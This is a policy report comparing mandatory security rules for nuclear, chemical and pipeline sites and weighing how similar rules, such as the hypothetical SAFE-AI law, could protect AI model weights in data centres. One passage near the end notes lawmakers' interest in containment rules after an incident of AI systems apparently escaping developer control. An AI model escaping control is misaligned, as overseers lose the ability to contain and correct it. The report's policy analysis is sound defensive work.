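Nobody can run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes the industry's safety and security rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The fear of a radioactive release justified strict rules before anyone had attacked a plant, and later incidents led the NRC to tighten them. In February 1993 a man drove through the gate at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and into a building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC then told plants to prepare for vehicle bombs and raised its requirements again after 11 September 2001.

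The NRC's security rules centre on the "design basis threat", a description of an attacker that every plant must be able to defeat. The published version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die. They may come in several teams, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider, and they may also use a vehicle bomb or hack the plant's computers. The NRC keeps secret such details as the number of attackers. RAND's security levels for AI also match defences to an attacker, but they do not have the force of law.

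The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires all power reactors to defend against the same defined attacker. It defines a separate attacker for fuel plants that hold enough material for a nuclear weapon, where theft is the bigger worry, and has lighter rules for research reactors.

Under a regulation from the 1960s, nuclear plants do not have to protect themselves against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job. In 2007 the NRC also decided not to add deliberate aircraft crashes to the design basis threat.

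Deciding where to draw this line invites lobbying. In 2006 GAO reported that NRC staff had dropped some weapons from a draft description of the attacker after the industry objected. GAO thought this made it look as if the NRC had considered what companies could afford to defend against rather than what terrorists might do. An AI standard that defined an attacker would face the same pressure, and secrecy would make it hard for the public to notice.

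The NRC checks plants through ordinary inspections and company reports, and it inspects plants with repeated or serious problems more closely. Since 2005 the law has also required a mock attack on each plant at least every three years. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach the equipment whose destruction would damage the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop it. If the team succeeds, the company must promptly correct the weakness.

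In the 1990s these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. After the post-2001 reforms, the NRC's annual reports to Congress recorded only a few failures a year. This is probably the best evidence from any of the four industries that mandatory rules improved security, because the exercises measure whether defenders stopped an attack rather than whether they had the right paperwork. But the tests also changed, so the earlier and later results are not strictly comparable.

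The exercises have weaknesses too. Plants get advance notice for safety reasons, so the guards are at their most alert. In 2004 the industry also hired Wackenhut, which guarded about half the plants, to manage the mock attackers, which meant the company could end up testing its own guards.

An announced exercise also cannot show how guards behave on an ordinary night. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The NRC had received a tip about this months earlier but had failed to confirm it. It later fined the plant's owner $65,000.

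The NRC can also suspend or revoke a plant's licence, and it publishes its enforcement actions. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in the industries they studied generally punished only serious, repeated or wilful violations and gave companies a chance to correct others. Some of the NRC's rules, including those on security, may soon change because a May 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise them.

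### Chemicals

In 2006 Congress told DHS to regulate chemical plants where terrorists could release poisonous chemicals or steal the ingredients for a bomb. DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007, and CISA later ran the programme.

Companies had to tell DHS if they held any of over 300 chemicals above a threshold quantity. DHS then decided which sites were high-risk and placed each in one of four tiers. By 2023 about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities (7%) were in the programme, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Congress had exempted some others, including public water systems, even though many water systems store chlorine.

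High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, access, background checks and cybersecurity. Each site wrote its own plan for meeting them. Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plan just because it lacked a particular measure, so a university laboratory could lock its storeroom instead of fencing the campus. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. DHS could order a company to correct problems, fine it or, in the worst case, shut the site down.

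DHS was slow to review the thousands of individual plans. It approved the first one in September 2012, more than five years after the rules took effect. In 2013, GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years, but DHS sped up and finished sooner.

The programme also depended on companies to identify themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It held many times the amount of ammonium nitrate that had to be reported to DHS, but it had never reported it. A rule for AI data centres based on which models they hold would have the same problem, since an inspector cannot tell from outside which models are there.

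The tiers gave companies a reason to make their facilities less dangerous. DHS told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of the listed chemicals, which could release a facility from the programme. Some may have done so for business reasons or moved the danger elsewhere. AI developers could respond to a similar rule by keeping their most valuable weights at fewer sites, which would make the weights easier to guard.

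Congress never made CFATS permanent, and its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, which then left for its summer break, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that chemical industry officials were among those who warned of the security risks. Trade groups have since supported attempts to revive the programme, including an amendment to a defence bill, according to 3E. The programme was still defunct as of September 2026.

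Site owners now decide how much security they need. CISA cannot inspect their sites, and it cannot require them to assess their weaknesses or even report what chemicals they hold. Its inspectors used to find problems such as unmonitored alarms and missing background checks. CISA will now learn of such problems only if a company reports them voluntarily.

CISA officials and the companies that GAO interviewed agreed that the worst loss was staff vetting, because only the government can check names against its terrorist watchlist. Under CFATS it checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 per match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, though being on the list does not prove that any of them was. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS rejected the idea because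 of legal, privacy and staffing problems.

CISA still offers free help through its voluntary ChemLock programme. But the agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and it has cut most on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

### Pipelines

Before 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. It did not track whether companies adopted them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

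In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account without multi-factor authentication. Before the attack, TSA had asked Colonial to take part in a voluntary security review, but the review had not taken place.

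TSA responded within weeks, using an emergency power that let it skip the usual public consultation. Its first directive told operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for weaknesses. A second, in July 2021, required specific defences.

Oil and gas groups complained that TSA had ignored differences in pipelines' operations and technology, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. For example, a fixed deadline for software updates may suit an office computer but not a pipeline controller that can't be updated without stopping the flow of fuel. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to require outcomes, which companies had to achieve by methods that TSA approved. One was keeping hackers in the office network from reaching the pipeline's controls. Consulting the industry first might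 have avoided the rewrite, but it would have delayed the first binding rules.

TSA has renewed the directives every year since. The version that took effect in May 2025 requires companies to identify their critical systems, divide their networks, control access and monitor for intruders, according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). In January, PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) reported that companies TSA has designated as critical must still submit a plan and carry it out once TSA approves it. Companies that violate the directives can face civil fines, as they can under other TSA security rules.

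A permanent rule has taken much longer. In November 2024 TSA proposed one for 293 transport companies, 115 of them pipeline operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Most would have to compare their security with a NIST framework every year and use independent assessors. A TSA official told Livesay (2024, *TSA official*) that companies' worries about how the government would handle their secrets influenced the rules on what they must submit. TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, so five years after Colonial, pipeline security still relied on emergency orders. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Trump administration's push to reduce regulation could delay or narrow the rule.

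No public study appears to have measured whether the directives made successful attacks rarer or less harmful. TSA asked the public to comment on its estimates of the directives' costs and benefits in the 2024 proposal.

### Whether the mandates improved security

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of regime produces the best security, because companies and regulators publish so little about how well defences perform. Most public information concerns compliance. An audit can show that a utility changed its passwords on time, but not whether the change kept out a Chinese intelligence service.

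There is better evidence that mandates change companies' behaviour. Some utilities disregarded NERC's standards while they were voluntary, and Colonial could put off a voluntary review without penalty. CFATS inspectors found and corrected faults that site owners had missed or tolerated. These cases show that companies left basic security gaps even when they had a great deal to lose, but not how many attacks the rules prevented.

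The end of CFATS could have provided a much better test, because about 3,200 sites lost their security rules on the same day and inspectors could have compared each site's fences, alarms and staff checks before and after. But CISA also lost its power to inspect, and it has not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO asked for the old inspection data and found that CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. GAO's report does not mention any terrorist attack on a chemical site since 2023, but such attacks were so rare before the lapse that three years without one prove little.

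If Congress regulates AI data centres, it could avoid this problem by paying for simulated attacks on a sample of sites before the rules take effect and repeating them afterwards. The detailed results would need to stay secret, but the government could publish the overall share of attacks that succeeded.

Mandates also take up staff time. Some companies told GAO that their cybersecurity staff spent up to half their time on regulatory compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is partly because different agencies require different reports about the same incident. A pipeline company with a port terminal could have to report one hack to the Coast Guard "without delay" and, under proposed rules, also to CISA, within 24 hours under the pipeline rule and 72 hours under CIRCIA.

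### What carries over to AI data centres

The mock attack is the most useful practice to copy for AI data centres. Testers could take control of one server and try to remove a usable copy of a model's weights. The result would be as clear as whether mock attackers reach a reactor's pumps. The government could also test every leading AI company regularly, because there are few of them. The NRC oversees about 50 power plant sites and TSA's proposed rule covers 115 pipeline operators, whereas CFATS staff struggled to review thousands of plans.

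Staff vetting is also relevant to AI data centres. Only the government can check applicants against the terrorist watchlist, and only the government can search intelligence files for their links to a foreign state. A mandate to vet staff would therefore also have to include a duty for an agency to help.

The nuclear rules' definition of the attacker is harder to apply to AI data centres. Nuclear plants do not have to defeat foreign governments, whereas RAND's two highest security levels are meant for that threat. A mandatory SL5 would therefore require more of a private company, in this respect, than the NRC requires of a reactor's owner. Nuclear plants can also rely on soldiers and police to deal with a foreign army, but no equivalent force is standing by to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a file. Either the companies must do more than nuclear plants do, or the government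 must defend them more directly.

Engineers also understand how a reactor or a power grid fails, so they can list the equipment that must survive and simulate the loss of a substation. Model weights can be stored in many places at once, and a thief needs only one copy. It is also much harder to predict what a thief would do with the model than what happens when a reactor loses its cooling. Regulators could still rank sites by what they hold, but the ranking would rest more on judgement and need revising with each new generation of models.

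Technology changes more slowly in the older industries than in AI. Virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several, has been routine in data centres for about two decades, but FERC approved CIP standards designed to accommodate it only in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028. The old rules let utilities seek exceptions where compliance would force them to scrap equipment early, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Two years is a reasonable wait for a utility whose equipment lasts for decades, but AI companies replace their best models several times in that time.

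Many electric utilities are regulated monopolies whose customers cannot leave and whose regulators let them recover approved security costs through electricity bills. AI operators have competitors and can build abroad, which makes the cost of a mandate harder to pass on. A mandate is still possible, however. Chemical companies also compete internationally, yet their trade groups asked for the lapsed federal chemical security program, CFATS, to be reinstated.

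An industry body like NERC may be the hardest part of the electricity model to reproduce quickly. NERC had been writing standards for decades before Congress gave them legal force, and utilities had long cooperated because a neighbour's failure could black out their own customers. AI developers do not depend on one another in this way. According to Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*, one bill in Congress would create a similar body for water utilities, while a rival bill would give the Environmental Protection Agency direct authority. If the first bill passes, it will show whether such a body works in an industry without NERC's history.

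NERC may soon have some authority over AI data centres. In October 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report, it asked FERC for permission to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, after FERC ordered it to address the risks these sites pose to the grid. Those risks are electrical, such as many sites disconnecting at once, and do not include model theft. But the register would identify the owner and operator of each covered site, which a security regulator would also need to know.

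## How a mandatory regime for AI data centres could work

Mitch and colleagues have outlined a hypothetical law, Securing Advanced Frontier Environment – AI (SAFE-AI), that would require developers of powerful models to meet security standards. It applies lessons from nuclear power, chemicals and other regulated industries. Nobody has proposed it in Congress, but it is detailed enough to test.

### The SAFE-AI plan

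Congress would first pass a law setting out which developers the regime covers and what the regulator can do. The regulator, an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department, would replace the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A five-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the biggest decisions on policy and enforcement.

Developers would register their models with the institute. They would report roughly how much computation they used to train each one and where they got the computing. SAFE-AI counts computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and uses the total to sort developers into tiers. Mitch and colleagues suggest these thresholds:

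| Tier | Operations used in training | What the developer must do | How the institute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ | Write a security plan that meets the basic standards and defends against foreign states | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Write a security plan that meets the basic standards | Yearly audits |
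| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10²³ | Register the model and meet the basic standards | The developer certifies itself |

The top threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A site with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days.

The basic standards, set at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, would specify which controls to install and how. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve certain outcomes, such as preventing a foreign state from copying or altering the weights, but could choose their own methods. These outcomes correspond to SL3 and SL4, so even Tier 1 developers would not have to reach SL5, the top level.

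Developers in the top two tiers would look for weaknesses in their systems, infrastructure, staffing and supply chain, and then write a plan to deal with them. Once the institute had approved the plan, its inspectors would visit, interview staff and check that the developer was following it. Hackers from the NSA or CISA would test the defences of the riskiest developers. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and every quarter they would report failed break-ins and how long their staff took to notice them. The institute would publish the common weaknesses each year without naming anyone. This would provide some of the evidence on security that the older regimes lack.

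A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, for example 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days for a moderate one. That is too short for some building work, but the institute could extend it. Fines would follow only if the developer did not fix the problem:

| Violation | Example | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to install core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
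| Critical | Wilful negligence | $10 million or more, plus a daily fine of, for instance, $5 million |

To protect smaller companies, the plan would cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%.

Many of these fines would be too small to change a company's decision. In the worked example above, a $200 million upgrade left the operator $100 million worse off, so it would rather pay a $10 million fine than upgrade. The fine for a critical violation would reach $100 million after 18 days, but with a cap of 2% of annual revenue, only a company with at least $5 billion in revenue could owe that much. A company with $1 billion in revenue could owe at most $20 million.

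The institute's power to stop a developer from training or releasing frontier models would be a much stronger threat. In the earlier example, where a developer lost $300 million of business to rivals during a month's delay, a month-long suspension would cost more than the upgrade. But regulators may hesitate to use such a drastic penalty, especially against a company whose models the government relies on.

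### What should trigger the rules

SAFE-AI uses training computation to decide whom to regulate, but a law could instead use a site's power demand, the number of chips or what a model can do. Each measure would cover different companies, even at a single site.

Suppose an operator leases a building from a landlord and fills it with 100,000 chips, which together with their cooling draw 150 megawatts. It rents the chips to three companies:

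- A leading developer uses 60,000 chips to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- A start-up uses 10,000 chips to adapt a model that anyone can download, and the result is very good at hacking. The total computation, including the original training, is 5 × 10²⁵ operations.
- A weather company uses 30,000 chips to train much smaller forecasting models.

| Trigger | Operator | Leading developer | Start-up | Weather company |
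|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs a site that draws over 100 megawatts | Covered | No | No | No |
| The company owns or rents over 20,000 chips | Covered | Covered | No | Covered |
| The company trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | No | Covered | No | No |
| The company developed a model with dangerous capabilities | No | Covered | Covered | No |

None of the four triggers covers the landlord.

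Power demand is the easiest criterion to check, because the electricity supplier has records of it. But a power threshold would put the same duties on a site that only forecast the weather as on an AI data centre. The leading developer could also run copies of its finished model at a 5-megawatt site below the threshold, and a thief could take the weights from there. A company could avoid a 100-megawatt threshold by building two 90-megawatt sites.

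The number of chips is a better measure of AI work, and chip sellers have records that a regulator could use. But chips improve quickly, so a threshold of 20,000 would represent far more computing in a few years than it does now. Senator Warner's separate bill on data centre taxes sets the threshold at one graphics processor, provided that at least 20% of the facility is for AI. King & Spalding points out that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%. It could refer to floor space, electricity or computing time, which could give different answers.

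Developers can estimate training computation before they start, so security could be in place before there are any weights to steal. But the regulator would depend heavily on the developers' own figures. Mitch and colleagues use computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, which becomes less accurate as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Under SAFE-AI, the start-up would be in Tier 2, with yearly audits but no duty to defend its hacking model against foreign states.

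A capability test would identify the start-up's model as dangerous, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and by then a thief could already have copied the model. The result may also depend on how hard the testers try. A developer could reasonably object to a fine if it could not have known in advance that its model would count as dangerous.

A law could combine these triggers. It would cover the largest models before training begins, based on the computation planned for training, and add smaller models if tests showed they had dangerous capabilities. The security rules would apply at any site, whatever its size, where a company kept unreleased weights for those models. Released weights would be exempt because anyone can download them. The regulator could also use electricity records to find large sites that no developer had mentioned.

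### Landlord, operator or developer

SAFE-AI puts the duty on the developer, which knows what its models can do and where it keeps them. A developer that owns its data centres could carry out the whole security plan itself. One that rents could encrypt the weights and restrict who uses them, but it would depend on its lease to have a careless guard replaced or the cooling controls secured.

The operator hires the guards and controls the doors, so a duty on the operator would deal with these problems directly. At the example site, a better fence would protect all three tenants. But the operator may not know what its tenants store, and if they use confidential computing, it cannot check. It would have to either protect the weather forecasts as carefully as the frontier model or rely on the tenants to tell it which needs more protection.

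The landlord usually has the smallest role in day-to-day security, but the operator may need the landlord's permission to add shielding or alter the walls. The law could require landlords to allow work that the regulator has approved.

A sensible regime would make each company responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for the weights and who can use them, and the operator for the building, its staff and the machines. After a theft, however, each might blame the other. If a guard let in a thief who then copied an unencrypted checkpoint, for example, both companies would be at fault. The law should let the regulator penalise both, because otherwise each would have an incentive to leave the problem to the other.

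A mandatory regime could also require developers to keep unreleased weights only at sites that had passed an inspection. Operators would then need to pass to win leading developers as customers. Unlike a voluntary certificate, this rule would bind even a developer that was short of chips. Under SAFE-AI, developers would already tell the institute where they got their computing, which would provide some of the necessary information. Congress would have to give inspectors the right to enter buildings that a developer only rents.

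### RAND's comparison of four approaches

Mitch and colleagues compare SAFE-AI with three alternatives: the industry certifier and the voluntary cooperation with government described earlier, and SecureAI, which would extend FedRAMP to developers whose models federal agencies use. The White House could create SecureAI through guidance and procurement rules, without a new law. A developer that passed an outside audit would get an authorisation lasting, for example, two years, but could lose it for failing to fix problems.

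| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Heavy |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements by Mitch and colleagues, based on interviews, earlier research and seven security regimes in other industries. SAFE-AI, SecureAI and the certifier are only proposals, so there are no results to compare.

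The report's own evidence also makes some of its ratings debatable. Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI to set the highest security bar, but it aims for SL3 and SL4, while SecureAI would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. SAFE-AI's advantage is that it would cover every developer of high-risk models, including those that do no government work. The report's summary suggests that certification would be a light burden, but its more detailed comparison rates the burden as moderate.

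The overall ranking is still plausible. A law can cover companies that would never volunteer, and it will cost them more. But the table cannot show whether the extra security is worth the extra cost, because it includes no figures for either.

### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to set a binding security standard for private AI data centres. The closest is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with Democratic support. It would regulate developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

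The bill's main duties would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same period. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. The plan would have to cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and could use them to turn a general duty into a detailed standard for developers.

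The bill has gaps, however. It does not list guards, buildings or staff vetting among the subjects that a plan must cover. A laboratory that had spent billions but had not yet sold anything would not meet the revenue test and would avoid the main duties. The Commerce Department could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

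Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would require 21 days of NSA access to a model, including its weights, before release, but it is not a security standard for data centres. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes the arrangement as a mandatory secure testing environment. The NSA could not block a release, however, and King & Spalding notes that the bill does not say what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days.

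S.5061 defines the models it covers by capability. A new board at NIST would develop the tests, along with recommendations on cybersecurity and on risks from employees. A developer that withheld access would have seven days to withdraw its model and give it to the NSA before the government began enforcement. The requirements would apply only once a developer was about to release a model, although a thief could steal the weights months earlier. Giving the NSA access could also create another copy of the weights to protect.

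Two other bills deal more directly with the places where companies train and run models, but neither would bind those companies. Representative Suhas Subramanyam's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) would require a strategy for defending data centres and the communities around them. Some of his Virginia constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA write a security guide covering training environments and the supply chain, PYMNTS reported.

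In April 2026 Michigan state representative Reggie Miller introduced *2026 House Bill 5849* (2026), which would require certain data centres to take security measures and penalise those that did not. If several states passed different versions, national operators might start to prefer a single federal rule.

### The outlook for 2027

In September 2026, the House agreed almost unanimously on who should pay for data centres' effect on the power grid. It voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centres pay for grid upgrades, according to Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. Security proposals had no comparable success. In the same week, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, and St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as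 House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

There was more interest in preventing AI systems from escaping their developers' control. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could also help against theft, for example by limiting outgoing traffic. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were reportedly working on a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

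Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form by then, but that the issues could carry over into 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help bills like Warner's, but President Trump could still veto them. A law on AI developers therefore looks more likely than one on data centre security, unless the developer law also includes duties for the sites where developers keep their models.

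### Britain's approach

The United Kingdom has chosen to regulate the data centre itself. In September 2024 it made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). This set no minimum security standard, so the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2025. The House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December 2026, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026).

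The bill would cover any data centre whose computing equipment has a rated power demand of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site solely for its own needs. According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and limit the effects of incidents. The details would come later, in regulations and a code of practice.

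Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the rules. It could enter buildings, interview staff, order temporary security measures and fine companies for each day that a breach continued. *New cyber obligations for tech suppliers and data centres* (2025) reported that the bill would also allow fines based on a company's turnover. techUK, a trade association, says that regulators could charge companies for the cost of overseeing them, but could not make a profit.

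Operators would have to notify the regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed. At the example site, the leading developer would therefore have a legal right to be told about a break-in that affected it, even if its lease did not include that right.

The British rules are mainly a response to outages. In July 2022 two data centres serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave, which took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. The government's paper does not mention model weights, and the duties concern the systems that keep the data centre's service running. It is unclear how much an operator would have to do to stop a thief who could copy a tenant's model without interrupting that service.

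The bill also excludes services that handle secret or top secret government data, whereas the White House's AI Action Plan proposed new standards first for data centres that handle such data. Britain is much closer than the United States to a binding rule for ordinary commercial sites.

Singapore has already passed a law creating a mandatory regime. The October 2026 law requires about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to have a licence, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The 10% figure is five times the example cap in SAFE-AI, though it applies only to local turnover. Both countries' rules cover data centres that are already running, so operators may have to change buildings designed before the rules existed.

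## Retrofitting existing data centres and what it costs

A retrofit adds security measures to a data centre that a company has already designed, built or opened. An operator can change login permissions in an afternoon, but shielding a hall full of running computers could require removing them first. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of bringing a whole AI data centre up to standard.

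### Which measures are hard to add later

Software and access rules are the easiest to change. On its existing machines, an operator can restrict access to checkpoints or require two people to approve any copying of the weights. The main cost is staff time. The SL5 Task Force's draft would ban interactive coding on systems that handle the weights directly, so researchers would have to test and digitally sign each program before running it there.

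Separating networks requires new cables, switches and gateways. Contractors can install much of this while the machines are running, though the operator may have to interrupt service to switch over. Operators can already isolate their management networks, as FAI recommends. Cutting the site off from outside networks is much harder. The SL5 draft would keep each group of systems with direct access to the weights in one facility and physically limit outgoing data. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The SL5 Task Force concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. A developer that already trains that way would have to redesign its training as well as its network.

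Staff vetting needs no building work, but at an existing site the operator has to vet engineers, guards and cleaners who already have passes. They keep the site running during the vetting, and the operator then has to escort or replace those who fail. The SL5 draft has five levels of vetting. Only people at the top level could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The task force leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without the government's help.

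Replacing hardware is expensive, and the right hardware may not be on sale. The SL5 Task Force wants accelerators that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. In March 2026 it noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on that computer's processor to isolate their memory. Chipmakers need years to develop this protection, so an operator that replaced every chip now could still fail to meet the task force's goal. IAPS also warns that attackers can plant backdoors in cables, cooling units and power equipment before installation. An operator that did not check its older equipment at the time may have to take it apart to find them.

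Changes to the building range from trivial to impossible. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says operators can add compact fingerprint or face scanners and modular doors without major structural work. Many changes just correct earlier mistakes. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) describes cameras meant to recognise faces but mounted 18 feet up, and fences and alarms that were not working when the data centre opened.

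Shielding, which keeps in the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, is a much bigger job. The SL5 draft calls for a continuous barrier across the walls, floor and ceiling, including around every pipe and duct, and for builders to include it in the original design as far as practicable. FAI found that data centre standards rarely call for enough protection against emissions outside classified settings, so most commercial halls probably lack this shielding. To retrofit a finished hall, contractors would need to shield the floor under racks that are already in place.

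Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* warns that converting an existing data centre into the kind of secure room used for intelligence work involves demolition, rework, downtime and a risk of failing accreditation. Armag sells purpose-built alternatives, so it has reason to stress these difficulties. Still, it is hard to dispute Armag's point that the owner may not know exactly how the original contractors built the data centre, and cannot go back and supervise them.

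It may also be impossible to add stand-off distance, the gap between the building and the nearest place where an attacker could leave a bomb. Doubling that distance means an attacker needs about eight times as much explosive to produce the same blast pressure. An operator cannot move the building, but it can put up barriers, buy neighbouring land or ask for a road to be closed.

At the highest security level, a retrofit may not be enough. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Nevo suggests that the government build small pilot sites, which could take in a model if its developer discovers after training that it needs much better protection. These sites would only run finished models, so the developer would still have to train its next model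 elsewhere.

### What the published figures cover

Dunton, writing for the Security Industry Association, reports that physical security takes up 5% or less of the budget for a new data centre, and under 1% at some of the largest companies. An older rule of thumb was 1% to 1.5%. The association is a trade group whose members sell security equipment and would like those budgets to be larger. The figures exclude cybersecurity and cover what companies spend on new buildings, which may be too little. Dunton says that companies that cut security from a construction budget often pay for it later as a retrofit, but gives no retrofit costs.

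Dunton's breakdown of a typical budget covers land, construction, power, cooling and fire suppression, but not computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that an AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Dunton's 5% would therefore apply only to the other $14 billion.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, but that covers complete new data centres and does not separate out the cost of security. The essay also calls for a federal study of which existing government and commercial sites could be retrofitted, and that study might provide a separate figure for security.

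Armag claims that one of its purpose-built secure data centres can cost about the same as a retrofit, again without giving a figure. The industry can price large retrofits when customers want them. Data Centre Review's *Liquid cooling retrofits could cut AI data centre upgrade costs* reports an estimate of about $2 million per megawatt for adding liquid cooling to an existing site, compared with at least $11 million for new liquid-cooled capacity. At that rate, adding it to a 100-megawatt site would cost about $200 million, though security work could cost far more or far less.

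### A worked example: 100,000 chips

Without a real estimate, a hypothetical site can show how the cost of upgrades compares with the cost of stopping the computers. The site has 100,000 chips, and its operator writes off the whole investment over four years. The upgrades are assumed to cost 5% of the investment and require a 30-day shutdown.

IFP's figure of $45,000 per chip was for the H100 at 2024 prices, and current chips cost much more. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site would cost up to $47 billion and hold 3,557 racks of NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Each rack holds 72 Rubin chips, so that is about $184,000 per chip.

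Many existing sites have older equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates a total cost of $4.5 million for each 72-chip GB200 rack, or $62,500 per chip.

| Site with 100,000 chips | H100 | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total investment | $4.5 billion | $6.25 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Cost of one idle day | $3.1 million | $4.3 million | $12.6 million |
| Cost of a 30-day shutdown | $92 million | $128 million | $378 million |
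| Upgrades at 5% of the investment | $225 million | $313 million | $920 million |

The Vera Rubin figures are uncertain. Foxconn priced each rack at $9.1 million, but *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* (Tom's Hardware) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million, which would lower the total to about $165,000 per chip. The 5% is also high if it covers only physical security. If it is applied to the building and its equipment, excluding the racks, as in Dunton's breakdown, the work would cost about $290 million for the Vera Rubin site, less than the shutdown.

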